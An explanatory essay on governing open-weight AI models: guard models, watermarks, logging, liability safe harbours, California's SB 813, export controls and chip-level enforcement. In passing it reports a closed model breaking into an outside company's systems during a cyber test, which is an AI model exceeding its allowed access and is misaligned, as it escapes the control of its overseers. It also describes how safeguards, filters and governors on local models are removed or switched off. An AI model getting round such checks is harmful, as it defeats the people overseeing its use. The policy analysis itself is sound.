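# Governance tools for open-weight AI models: safety modules, provenance marks and log inspection

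## Open-weight models and the tools that can accompany them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. They are stored in files, and anyone who has the files can run the model and change it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a large language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face, the best-known public site for sharing models, offers these weights for download, with instructions for running the model on one's own server.

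A developer that trains and releases an open-weight model cannot monitor its use or recall it. Three tools could still provide some oversight: safety modules that users can configure or switch off, marks that identify content as AI-generated, and inspection of usage logs by outsiders. How well each tool works depends on where the model runs and who controls the machine.

People often call these models "open source", which usually overstates what the developer has published. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, notes that most such releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.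 Some developers do release more, such as a Swiss public consortium that published its weights, data and training code together. The distinction matters less for oversight than for science, because the weights alone are enough to run and alter a model.

### One request in three settings

Suppose someone asks a model to draft a letter. The request goes to the computer that holds the weights. Software there usually adds standing instructions (the "system prompt") before the request, then splits the text into short pieces called tokens and uses the weights to calculate a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation until the letter is complete. The weights only turn tokens into probabilities. Checking the request and the letter, marking the letter, and storing a copy all require ordinary software, and whoever controls the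 computer decides whether that software runs.

When a developer runs a model on its own service, it controls the whole process from request to response. The request arrives under an account, so the developer may know who is asking. One filter can stop the request before it reaches the model, and another can stop the response before it reaches the user. One way to watermark text is for the software to favour some tokens over others in a pattern that a detector can later find. For an image, the software can attach a signed record of origin to the file. The developer can also store the exchange, look for patterns of misuse across many accounts and suspend a customer. If the request comes through another company's product, such as a tutoring site, that company is the deployer. It also sees the exchange and can filter, mark or record it.

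A third-party host can also run the same weights on its own computers. *AI Goes Off the Grid* (2025), a review of locally run AI, gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that needs several servers in a data centre. Anyone with such servers can offer the model away from DeepSeek's own machines in China. The host can do everything the developer could do in the previous case, while the developer receives no prompts, logs or account names. Whether the host filters or keeps records depends on its own policy and the law where it operates, and a customer who dislikes the policy may find another host with the same model.

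In local deployment, the laptop case, a model runs on the user's own computer with no outside service involved. Kimi K3.1 Pro would not fit on a laptop, since it takes up about 2.8 terabytes at one byte per weight. But a model with eight billion weights, stored at half a byte each, needs about four gigabytes, and many laptops have room for that. The request never leaves the machine. The program that runs the model may include a filter or keep a history, but the user installed that program and can configure or replace it. *AI Goes Off the Grid* notes that nobody outside can monitor the exchange without breaking into the computer. The letter does leave the machine once the user sends it, so a mark in its text is the only one of the three tools from which an outsider could still learn anything about the model, provided that the mark was put there and is still present.

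### Changing the weights

Anyone who holds the weights can also change them, and three methods are common. Fine-tuning is further training on new examples. A technique called LoRA adjusts only a small fraction of the numbers, so many models can be fine-tuned on a single consumer graphics card. Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one without further training. Quantisation stores the weights at lower precision so that a model fits on cheaper hardware. Going from sixteen bits per weight to four cuts the memory to a quarter.

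Most people who modify open-weight models want a better or cheaper model and aren't trying to remove safeguards. However, Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on ordinary, benign datasets can accidentally weaken a model's safety training. A developer's tests of the original model are therefore only a limited guide to the safety of the modified versions in circulation.

### What release takes away

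Closed models are easier to recall than open-weight models, as two OpenAI releases show. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found the new one excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had over three million downloads a month when the paper was written. OpenAI had no comparable way to undo that release. Taking files off a website makes a model harder to get, but existing copies still work and circulate. Hugging Face once removed a model that its maker had fine-tuned on hateful posts from the forum 4chan, but people could still download it elsewhere.

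A developer that releases a model openly also loses central monitoring and the ability to force updates. A developer that runs its own service can check who its customers are and enforce its rules on use. After an open release, it cannot see patterns of abuse or trace a particular misuse to its source. The provider of a closed model can fix a flaw for every user at once, whereas a fix to an open model reaches only those who choose to install it. If many products rely on the same few base models, a flaw in one of those models can persist in every product built on it.

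Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They write that anyone with enough data and training can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make doing so difficult. The largest models already take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, and Tse and colleagues conclude that misuse of frontier open-weight models is concentrated among well-resourced actors. These hardware requirements offer some protection, but less as hardware gets cheaper and small models improve.

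Developers cannot reverse any of these losses, but they can open a closed model at any time, which is a reason to go slowly. Casper and colleagues recommend staged release, in which a developer first offers limited access and watches for unexpected uses. Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the model appeared on the company's own service on 23 October with a promise of the weights by 4 November, which left only twelve days to learn how people would use it.

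### What release gives

Outside researchers can study an open model in ways that a closed service does not allow. Some interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal calculations, needs direct access to the weights. The release of DeepSeek-R1 made independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier. Auditors can also check a developer's claims against the model itself.

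Adaptation matters most to users whom large firms have little reason to serve. Fine-tuning can fit a model to a language with few speakers or to a narrow professional task. Models small enough for a phone work offline. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal.

Confidentiality is a strong reason to run a model locally. Researchers have used local models to anonymise radiology reports so that patient data stay on the premises. Lawyers worry that a cloud service's logs could expose privileged communications or cause a client to lose the privilege in court. Using a local model removes that worry.

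Open weights also reduce dependence on a few firms, which might raise prices, narrow their terms or discontinue a product. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, notes that an open model offers a dependable base that its provider cannot change or withdraw. For the same reason, the developer cannot recall the model or force users to update it. Likewise, a law firm can keep its prompts out of a provider's logs, but no provider can then monitor how the firm uses the model. Any tool that restores some of the developer's control is likely to reduce these benefits to users, and much of the disagreement about such tools is over how much.

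### Three tools and where they can sit

A safety module is a separate component that checks or limits a model's inputs, outputs or actions. A school that runs an open model on its own server might add a guard model, a smaller model trained to classify text, to block graphic violence. Staff could make the guard model less strict for a history class or switch it off.

A provenance mark is any machine-readable sign that AI made or altered a piece of content. For example, an image generator might add an invisible pattern to every picture so that a newspaper with the right detector can later identify the picture as AI-generated.

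Log inspection means that someone other than the record-keeper examines records of a model's use. If a host promises to suspend accounts that ask for malware, an auditor could check a sample of its records to see whether it does.

*AI Goes Off the Grid* proposes tools for local AI that are similar to safety modules, provenance marks and log inspection: configurable safe runtime environments, content provenance and distributed monitoring. How much these tools can achieve depends heavily on where they are placed. A protection or mark can be in the weights, in the software the developer releases with them, or around the place where the model runs.

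| | Inside the weights | Beside them, in released software | Around the place where the model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on use | Refusals or gaps in knowledge from training (a built-in safeguard) | A guard model or filter supplied with the weights | A filter on the host's servers |
| Marks | A watermark trained or edited into the weights | A marking step in the program that generates output | A mark the host adds before sending the output |
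| Records | None, since running a model leaves its weights unchanged | A logging function in the program | Logs kept by the host or deployer |
| What a user must do to avoid it | Change the weights, or find a copy that someone else has changed | Switch the component off or use other software | Move to another host or run the model locally |

The tools in the middle column are the weakest against an unwilling user. Casper and colleagues write that filters can be very valuable to release with a model, but that anyone with access to the model can trivially disable them. They therefore leave such filters off their list of safeguards specific to open-weight models. This weakness doesn't affect the school in the example, because it wants the filter.

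Protections inside the weights are harder to remove. Moonshot tried one with Kimi K3.1 Pro by cutting hacking data before releasing the weights, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls the company's account of this step frank and unusual for a product launch, but warns that a launch post is not a technical report. Evidence on the general method is mixed: keeping a whole scientific field out of training seems to produce a lasting gap in what a model can do, while filtering aimed at simple habits, such as refusing harmful requests, does not. Hacking is a difficult case because attack and defence draw on much of the same knowledge.

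### How far open models trail closed ones

Governing open-weight models matters more as they become more capable. AISI estimated in July 2026 that the leading open models trailed the best closed models in cyber capability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI treats this gap as time for defenders to prepare, using the strongest closed models before similar capability is available without the same safeguards.

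The two ends of that range come from different tests. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a program, the open model GLM-5.2 from Z.AI did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. AISI also ran models through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI regards the network result as weaker evidence because it is based on fewer tests, and the simulated network had no active defenders. AISI's testers also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

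In a joint test, UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that Kimi K3, a newer open model, reached step 17 of the same network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest US models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In October the research group Epoch AI put the cyber gap at six to seven months, based on GLM-5.3. Mantell and Stewart summarise this estimate in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) and add that some of the scores behind it come from only a few tests.

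The latest estimate of the gap between open and closed models comes from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026). On three new simulated networks with stronger defences, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5, a closed model that Anthropic had released in June, about five months before Kimi's weights came out. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held while openly available models have become more capable. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the closed frontier of June even though Moonshot had reduced its hacking skills. Without a test of an unreduced version, nobody outside the company can say how much the reduction achieved.

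The gap is somewhat smaller on measures of general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long before 3 December a closed model had first reached each leading open model's score. The lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 for Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open model. Such figures depend on the measurement date. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out and grew because no better open model followed. The figures also count only publicly available models, and a laboratory may have reached the same score earlier in private.

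Few of these leading models would run on a laptop, but Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to fit on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

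## The case for voluntary tools under the user's control

Some people who study local AI conclude that oversight on private machines has to come from tools that users choose to run. Bahrad Sokhansanj, who works in engineering at Drexel University and runs a law office, argues for this view in detail in *Local AI Governance* (2025), the peer-reviewed version of *AI Goes Off the Grid*. The paper reviews existing safeguards and laws, then proposes alternatives suited to AI on private computers.

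Sokhansanj's argument begins with enforcement. Most AI rules assume that an identifiable company runs the model and can monitor its use, but when people run a model locally, there is no such company. To find out whether someone was using a local model to analyse private data or make a deepfake, the authorities would have to monitor personal computers, which he considers impractical and a violation of individual rights. Countries can't easily keep these models out either. China's internet controls can block a foreign chatbot, but a model that someone has downloaded or brought in on a drive runs without any connection to a foreign service.

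If a mandate did reach private machines, compulsory tracing of content would undermine the privacy and autonomy that lead many people to run models locally. An activist, for example, could no longer draft a leaflet anonymously. Sokhansanj adds that people who fear liability may withdraw from public discussion and hide their work. Development would then continue, but others would be less likely to notice a problem.

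This reasoning is strongest for models run on laptops and applies much less to a company that hosts models for thousands of customers. Sokhansanj accepts that running open models in a data centre generally requires investment and a physical presence, which make oversight easier.

### The ethical runtime environment

Sokhansanj's main technical proposal is an "ethical runtime environment", a layer of safety modules around a local model that users can configure, change or switch off. It would combine limits on content, checks on the model itself, a "governor" that can halt the model, and optional logs.

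The user sets the limits. A therapist could block output that might harm vulnerable patients, and a parent could set boundaries for a child's conversations with the model. Both would be protecting someone else. The child may not have the password, so the tool is voluntary only for the parent.

Software for this part already exists. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two open-weight guard models that apply whatever policy a developer gives them. A parent with some technical skill could describe in ordinary language which conversations to block. The guard model reads this policy together with a message and returns a classification, with reasons if the parent wants them. To change the limits, the parent only has to edit the text. OpenAI has also published teen-safety policies that the parent could adapt or translate. But a family laptop would need memory for the guard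 model on top of what the main model uses. The smaller guard model has about 20 billion weights, which take up about ten gigabytes at half a byte each.

Integrity checks guard against models that aren't what they appear to be. Attackers can replace a legitimate model on a public repository with a malicious one, or plant harmful text in data that other people use for fine-tuning. Sokhansanj wants the runtime environment to catch such tampering without stopping users from altering their own models, but he doesn't specify how. One simple option is a checksum, a short code, computed from a file, that changes if the file does. With ordinary software, a user can already compare a download's checksum with the one the developer published, then save a new checksum after each deliberate change. However, a checksum only shows whether a file has changed, so it would miss a flaw that was there from the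 start.

The governor is a separate program that monitors the model as it runs. If the model crosses one of the user's limits, the governor shuts it down unless the user expressly allows it to continue. It would run in a sandbox, an isolated space with restricted access to the rest of the computer, like those that operating systems already use against malware. Many coding assistants do something similar on a small scale when they require permission before running a command. A governor could catch mistakes, such as sending a therapist's notes to the wrong address. It would not stop a user who wants the harmful result, because that user can give permission.

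Sokhansanj illustrates logging with a researcher whose work is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge can help or harm. An AI model that designs proteins, for example, may help to treat a disease or to make a toxin. The researcher could log each session and monitor the model's outputs. If a colleague later questioned an experiment, the researcher could use the log to show what the model had produced. Keeping a log is technically easy, but the researcher decides whether to keep one and who may read it. An outsider would have to trust the researcher that the log was complete.

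A skilled user can already assemble parts of the environment: a guard model, a checksum and a log. Sokhansanj proposes that researchers and open-source developers build the integrated version, with optional modules for needs such as medical privacy or academic integrity. He expects users to resist tools that are unintuitive or require technical skill, and warns that heavy processing could also limit adoption. He recommends starting with lightweight prototypes that plug into the programs people already use to run local models.

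### Makers of free safety tools

Several organisations that build free safety software hold a similar view. ROOST, which develops open tools for online safety, worked with OpenAI for months on gpt-oss-safeguard. In *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency*, ROOST's technology chief, Vinay Rao, says that "organizations deserve to freely study, modify and use critical safety technologies". ROOST calls the approach "bring your own policy" because an organisation can apply its own rules instead of OpenAI's. It also welcomes the fact that nobody can withdraw the model, so a school that relies on it as a filter will not lose it.

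Hugging Face's *Toward Community-Governed Safety* (2025) argues that safety "cannot scale if it remains proprietary". When a few companies write all the rules, their blind spots affect everyone, and users can neither see nor repair them. The article acknowledges that OpenAI released the guard model but not the policies and examples that guide its own safety systems. It calls for public registries of community-developed safeguards, shared safety benchmarks, and governance that doesn't depend on companies alone.

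This work shows that adjustable safety tools are technically feasible. It provides less evidence about private users, because ROOST and its partners mainly address developers and organisations that moderate online platforms. Unlike a platform, someone running a model at home may have no staff to write policies and no reputation to protect.

### Community labels and public repositories

Sokhansanj takes the same voluntary approach to provenance marks. Open-source communities would agree on how to label AI-generated content and uphold the practice through peer review, reputation and moderation. Journalists, researchers and programmers could develop rules for their own fields, and creators could set up ways to prove authorship. Free detection tools would help identify AI-generated content that has no label. Users could still write anonymously about sensitive political subjects.

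Sokhansanj hopes that labelling will become a social norm that people want to uphold, and suggests payments for properly labelled products as an added incentive. This seems most plausible where the label benefits the person who applies it, such as a news photographer who wants to prove where a picture came from. Someone spreading a fake video has a reason to leave the label off. Sokhansanj also recognises that if communities set different standards, bad actors can choose the most permissive one. Detection tools already exist, but he describes the wider scheme as a starting point.

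Sokhansanj's remaining technical proposal is to monitor public repositories instead of private computers. Open projects often publish their code, fine-tuning data, error reports and feature requests. Reviewers could use this material to spot a potentially harmful project early, or to certify one that follows a community's ethical principles. One group has built research software that does part of this. It applies formal rules to public information about projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and flags ethical violations. Sokhansanj knows that developers might see such tracking as surveillance, so he wants the oversight to come from within their communities.

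Repository oversight can only cover what people choose to publish, and even there, noticing a problem may be easier than acting on it. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, points out that models with their safeguards removed are already on Hugging Face. Many are openly advertised as "uncensored", so finding them takes no special monitoring, but there is no agreement on which of them, if any, a repository should take down.

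### Safe harbours and California's SB 813

People need a reason to adopt voluntary tools, and the main legal incentive Sokhansanj proposes is a liability safe harbour. It would protect developers and users who took verifiable precautions if the model then caused harm they couldn't reasonably have anticipated or prevented. To qualify, a developer might have to document the model's capabilities and defend it against prompts designed to bypass its safeguards. A user might have to follow the developer's safety guidelines, and a law could also reward the use of provenance marks. Ohio has a similar law for cybersecurity, and organisations with reasonable security controls can use it to avoid liability for data breaches. Critics of that approach say it gives powerful companies blanket immunity.

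A safe harbour gives the weakest incentive to people who run models on private machines. It is valuable to anyone who fears a lawsuit, such as a company with a public name and substantial assets. A person whose use nobody can see has little liability to escape, and would have to reveal something about that use to prove they had taken precautions.

California considered a related idea in Senate Bill 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney. The March 2025 version would have had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. Certification would have been a defence against claims for injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* praised the bill for managing risk through voluntary cooperation without heavy-handed regulation.

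The California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), called this immunity a dangerous gap in consumer protection. In its hypothetical example, a company buys a certified self-driving system, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of them killed a pedestrian, the family could hold neither the company nor the developer liable. The committee also expected certifiers to lower their standards as they competed for clients. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier itself.

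McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken due care. An injured person could overcome this presumption with evidence. By January 2026, the provisions listed in the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) no longer included any protection from liability. TechNet, a technology trade association that had opposed the bill from the start, now objected that it "lacks clear incentives".

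Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much-reduced bill on 9 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria for independent AI verifiers by 1 January 2028, but nobody has to hire one. If someone sues over harm from AI, an audit that followed the recognised standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that Newsom also approved a state registry of AI auditors.

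California therefore kept the voluntary audits but dropped the guaranteed reward. The remaining provisions may add little to existing law. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who opposed the original bill, had argued that courts could already consider whether a company followed sound safety standards. The law gives companies some reason to seek an audit but offers almost nothing to a person running a model at home.

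### Punishing harmful uses

A related position is to leave AI tools alone and use the law against people who do harm with them. The Abundance Institute (2024), a US think tank, told a federal agency that enforcing the law after concrete harm occurs is likely to be more effective and adaptable, whether the tool is open or closed. GitHub's *Helping policymakers weigh the benefits of open source AI* also warns that restricting models is "likely to inhibit beneficial use more than prevent criminal abuse".

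*AI safety is not a model property* (2024), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives a technical argument for putting most defences outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output. A persuasive email may be ordinary marketing or an attempt to steal a password, and the model that writes it often cannot distinguish the two. The defence against a fraudulent email could instead be the recipient's spam filter, which works equally well whether a closed model, a local model or a person wrote the email.

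The debate became more heated in 2026 as US officials considered limits on Chinese open-weight models. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, complains that the dispute is now less about what AI can do than about who may build, copy and distribute it. *Responsibility follows control* reports that more than 230 companies and organisations signed an industry letter defending open weights. The essay itself argues that "responsibility should follow meaningful control". But those who oppose bans don't always support purely voluntary tools. *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that both companies urged regulators to focus on specific risks and misuse, yet Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants mandatory testing of the most powerful models.

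Punishing harmful uses keeps the state out of private computers until there is evidence of harm. But investigators have to find the person responsible, and Sokhansanj himself writes that misuse of local models is hard to detect and even harder to trace to an individual. Punishment is also a poor remedy for very large-scale harm.

### People who would not volunteer

The main objection to voluntary tools is that people who intend harm will not use them. A fraudster has no reason to install a governor or label a fake video. In his review, Sokhansanj criticises companies' voluntary safety commitments because they depend on buy-in, as his own proposals do. He says this problem is even greater in a decentralised system, where far more people would have to take part.

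One reply is that most of the harm these tools could prevent may be accidental or casual. Sokhansanj notes that users may cause harm unknowingly because they don't understand how a model works or which safeguards it has. A careless user may also run a model that someone else has tampered with. In an informal test in May 2025, Sokhansanj asked several models for election disinformation. The cloud services refused, with one partial exception, while the models on his laptop generally complied. Most of the local models had not had their safeguards removed, so a user could have obtained the disinformation without technical skill. A filter that came with the program might discourage someone acting on a whim, if they left it on.

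Nobody has measured how much harm from local AI is accidental. Sokhansanj writes that misuse is hard to track and that the evidence largely has to be extrapolated from other kinds of AI. Counting incidents would not be enough to measure the harm, because their severity varies. If 99 accidents each caused $1,000 of damage and one deliberate attack caused $1 million, a tool that prevented every accident would stop 99% of the incidents but only about 9% of the damage. The case for voluntary tools is therefore much stronger for everyday mistakes than for rare attacks by determined people.

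Critics also dispute the premise that mandates are pointless if some people can evade them. A commentary in Tech Policy Press compares this with the claim that only outlaws will have guns if guns are outlawed, and replies that many governments have banned guns and improved public safety. The comparison is imperfect, since police can seize a gun but not every copy of a file. Still, a rule would change which models most people come across even if only large repositories and law-abiding companies followed it.

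## The case for binding duties, control of hosting and limits on release

Critics of the voluntary approach agree that someone should have binding obligations, but they disagree about who. Some would place duties on developers before they publish a model's weights. Others would control the companies that distribute and run models, or the chips that models run on. A third proposal would tie how widely a model is released to the evidence that release is safe. Several writers support more than one approach.

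### Duties on developers before release

A developer can do little about an open-weight model after publishing it, so its duties have to apply before then. Tse and colleagues describe what a careful developer should do at each stage in a voluntary framework, which could also serve as a draft of legal requirements. Z.AI, which co-wrote it, publishes some of the strongest open models and so has an interest in rules that permit release.

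People who run the weights themselves can skip any marking step, and changing the weights may remove a built-in mark. Tse and colleagues therefore count the "absence of enforceable AI content labeling" among the risks of open release. Fraudsters could produce phishing messages and fake videos in bulk without detectable signs of AI, and investigators would find it harder to trace them. The framework still recommends watermarks and metadata because they already help researchers study how AI-generated content spreads.

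Tse and colleagues also want lower capability thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones. A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a developer must add protections or hold a model back. Suppose an open model and a closed model are equally good at finding software flaws. The closed model's provider can limit requests and suspend an account that attacks a hospital, but nobody can do this for the open model. A level of skill that is acceptable in the closed model may therefore be too high in the open one.

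One release also reaches every kind of user, from people who use the model unchanged to organisations with the resources of a developer. Skilled users can make the model more dangerous in everyone else's hands, because once a professional team has removed the safeguards and published the result, an ordinary user only has to download it.

The right threshold depends partly on how well a society can defend itself. A model with some knowledge of dangerous biology adds less risk where companies that make DNA to order check every request. Tse and colleagues ask developers to weigh such factors in a "holistic judgment", but don't specify how much lower the threshold for an open model should be. They also accept that different developers will reach different conclusions about the same model. A law would need a firmer standard, since a company keen to release a model could emphasise the factors in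 its favour.

Their testing duties are more concrete. Ordinary tests of a finished model show only the minimum it can do, so Tse and colleagues want the developer to fine-tune a copy for harmful tasks under controlled conditions and base the release decision on that version. The developer should then compare the results with what is already available, because a model adds little risk if people can easily get the same abilities elsewhere. However, small increases in risk might each look acceptable and still add up. If five successive releases each raised the risk by 5%, the total increase would be about 28%. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to review the cumulative trend as well.

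Guard models and documentation would accompany the weights. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that anyone can disable a guard model, but think it can still prevent accidents, deter unsophisticated misusers and give other developers a starting point. Sokhansanj values guard models for similar reasons. A binding duty would settle who must supply guard models, but it wouldn't prevent the person running the model from switching them off.

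In August 2026, the US government's safety review for advanced models was voluntary and apparently excluded open-weight ones. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, Mark MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, calls on Congress to make reviews mandatory and include open-weight models. His example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got into an outside company's systems during a cybersecurity test. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version. MacCarthy sees no reason why that plan should excuse the company from the same testing, because a model can misbehave in ordinary use whether or not its weights are public.

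Opponents answer that such a review would examine the wrong model, since people who intend harm will use a version without safeguards. MacCarthy himself describes a test in which a researcher asked a modified Chinese model for help in starting a pandemic and received an answer, though he doesn't report whether it was accurate. He replies that fine-tuning can remove the safeguards from closed models too. That is true, but the provider of a closed model can close the account of a customer who does it. The tests that Tse and colleagues propose are a better reply, because reviewers can assume that someone will remove the safeguards and still judge whether the weights are safe to publish. The reviewers' judgment matters only if someone can stop a release, and MacCarthy accepts that mandatory reviews need a ban on models that fail them.

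Duties on the original developer don't cover people who alter the model later. Tse and colleagues treat responsibility for harmful modifications as an open question. A developer's licence may restrict how people use a model, but those restrictions don't reliably carry over to modified copies that others upload.

### Repositories, clouds and liability

After release, many people still get models from a few websites, and the largest models usually run on rented computers. Tse and colleagues describe distribution platforms and downstream deployers as the main remaining points of control, because they can check who their customers are and monitor use. MacCarthy would enforce a ban through repositories such as Hugging Face and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. He expects a banned model to survive on the dark web, but thinks ordinary companies would not want to get it there.

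Some opponents of restrictions also see a role for these companies. Stout, who wants to abandon export controls that fail to achieve their aims, thinks firms providing access to models are often best placed to deal with misuse. The International Center for Law & Economics warns against overstating the importance of chip restrictions and neglecting cloud services, identity systems and monitoring tools. Policing a repository would still take a lot of work. Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and a banned model could reappear there under another name.

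Liability would give commercial distributors of open-weight models a financial reason to provide working safety features. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) proposes making them liable for foreseeable harm when those features are defective or missing. These distributors include cloud providers, hosting platforms and companies that sell fine-tuning services. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, models the proposal on the European Union's revised product liability law, which covers commercially supplied software.

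Suppose a cloud company rents out a model with its safeguards removed, and a health chatbot built on it tells a patient to take a dangerous dose. The patient would have to show that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the company had been careless. A host facing such claims would have reason to test models before offering them. Gomes also cites a proposal from the R Street Institute, a US think tank, to shield developers of lower-risk models, such as educational tools, when third parties misuse them. This would combine the threat of liability with the kind of safe harbour Sokhansanj wants.

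Distributor liability has less effect where no business is involved. The European law exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, and Gomes acknowledges that liability does not address non-commercial misuse. A hobbyist who posts a modified model for free might therefore escape liability, and no distributor monitors someone who runs it at home. Liability could also make hosts more intrusive. A company that expects lawsuits has a reason to keep detailed records of its customers' use, which many users of local models want to avoid.

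### Export-control chokepoints

Governments also use export controls, which require a licence before certain goods or technologies go to foreign users. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that these controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, "but only at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is a stage that users or suppliers can't easily avoid and a government can reach.

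A US order from June 2026 shows both the power and the drawbacks of controlling a chokepoint. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't verify each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) reports that the government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. Cody argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable models were available elsewhere.

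The order worked immediately because Anthropic ran the models on its own service. If the weights had already been public, downloaded copies would have kept working even after Anthropic closed that service. The order may also have made open models more attractive. An article in Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, describes a loss of trust among users worldwide that will be hard to repair. It adds that the US defence contractor Palantir afterwards encouraged customers to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate".

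According to the law firm Perkins Coie, a US rule from January 2025 required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, but did not control open-weight models. The government withdrew the rule that May. By 2026 the debate had moved to hosting. According to another article in Lawfare, the Trump administration was reportedly considering trade restrictions on Moonshot and an order making US companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Such an order could keep a model off American clouds, but would not directly affect foreign clouds or copies already on private computers.

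Gomes draws on the history of export controls to question controls on the weights themselves. Export controls have worked reasonably well for physical goods that officials can trace, but the US attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s failed because people could copy the code. Weights are also files, so Gomes looks to control the chips that run them instead. MacCarthy, by contrast, thinks that controlling repositories and clouds would keep a banned model away from most users. Both may be right about different people, because a company that needs a reliable supplier is much easier to deter than someone looking for one illicit copy.

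### Rules built into chips

Gomes wants to allow wide distribution of weights while new chips enforce some rules. Training runs above a set size would leave a signed record. The most capable models would run only on approved installations, which would prevent unauthorised copying. The hardware would also report periodically to an oversight authority and lose some functions if it failed to report. Offline machines could use licences that their owners renew periodically.

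Chip design and production are highly concentrated, with Nvidia and the manufacturer TSMC dominant, so a government would need the cooperation of very few companies. But the rules are poorly suited to the problem. Gomes criticises European law because removing a model's safeguards takes far too little computing to reach the law's thresholds, yet a logging rule with its own size threshold could have the same gap. Binding a model to approved installations also conflicts with openness, since anyone may copy and run an open-weight model. Chips already in use would remain outside the scheme for years. Gomes accepts this and compares the transition to the phase-out of leaded petrol, which reduced harm long before it was complete.

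A government that can restrict chips remotely could also use that power against critics or commercial rivals. Gomes would require several parties to approve any shutdown, let independent auditors inspect a record of every enforcement action, and give civil-society groups formal seats in the oversight body. The rules would expire unless the participating governments renewed them. These protections address the fear that a single government would control shutdowns, but they depend on an international body that does not yet exist.

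The broader objection to controlling hosts or chips is that users may move somewhere with less oversight. Gomes uses this argument against restricting access to open models. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. US authorities also broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips. Neither case directly measures displacement among users of open-weight models, because the survey concerned public services and the smuggling concerned hardware. Still, both are good reasons to expect that some users would move. Whether the controls are worthwhile depends on how many people leave, and particularly on whether the most dangerous users are among them.

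### Release in proportion to demonstrated safety

In *Beyond the Binary* (2025), Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations propose a tiered system in which a developer may open a model only as far as the evidence of safety allows. They conclude that if no safe form of release exists, the model "must not be released at all".

Supporters of binding duties object to letting each company decide how to safeguard its models. In 2025 Anthropic applied extra protections to Claude Opus 4, a closed model, because it might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's updated R1 outperformed it on general benchmarks, yet anyone could download R1. General benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, so this comparison doesn't establish that R1 was equally dangerous, but it shows how differently two companies could treat models of similar general ability.

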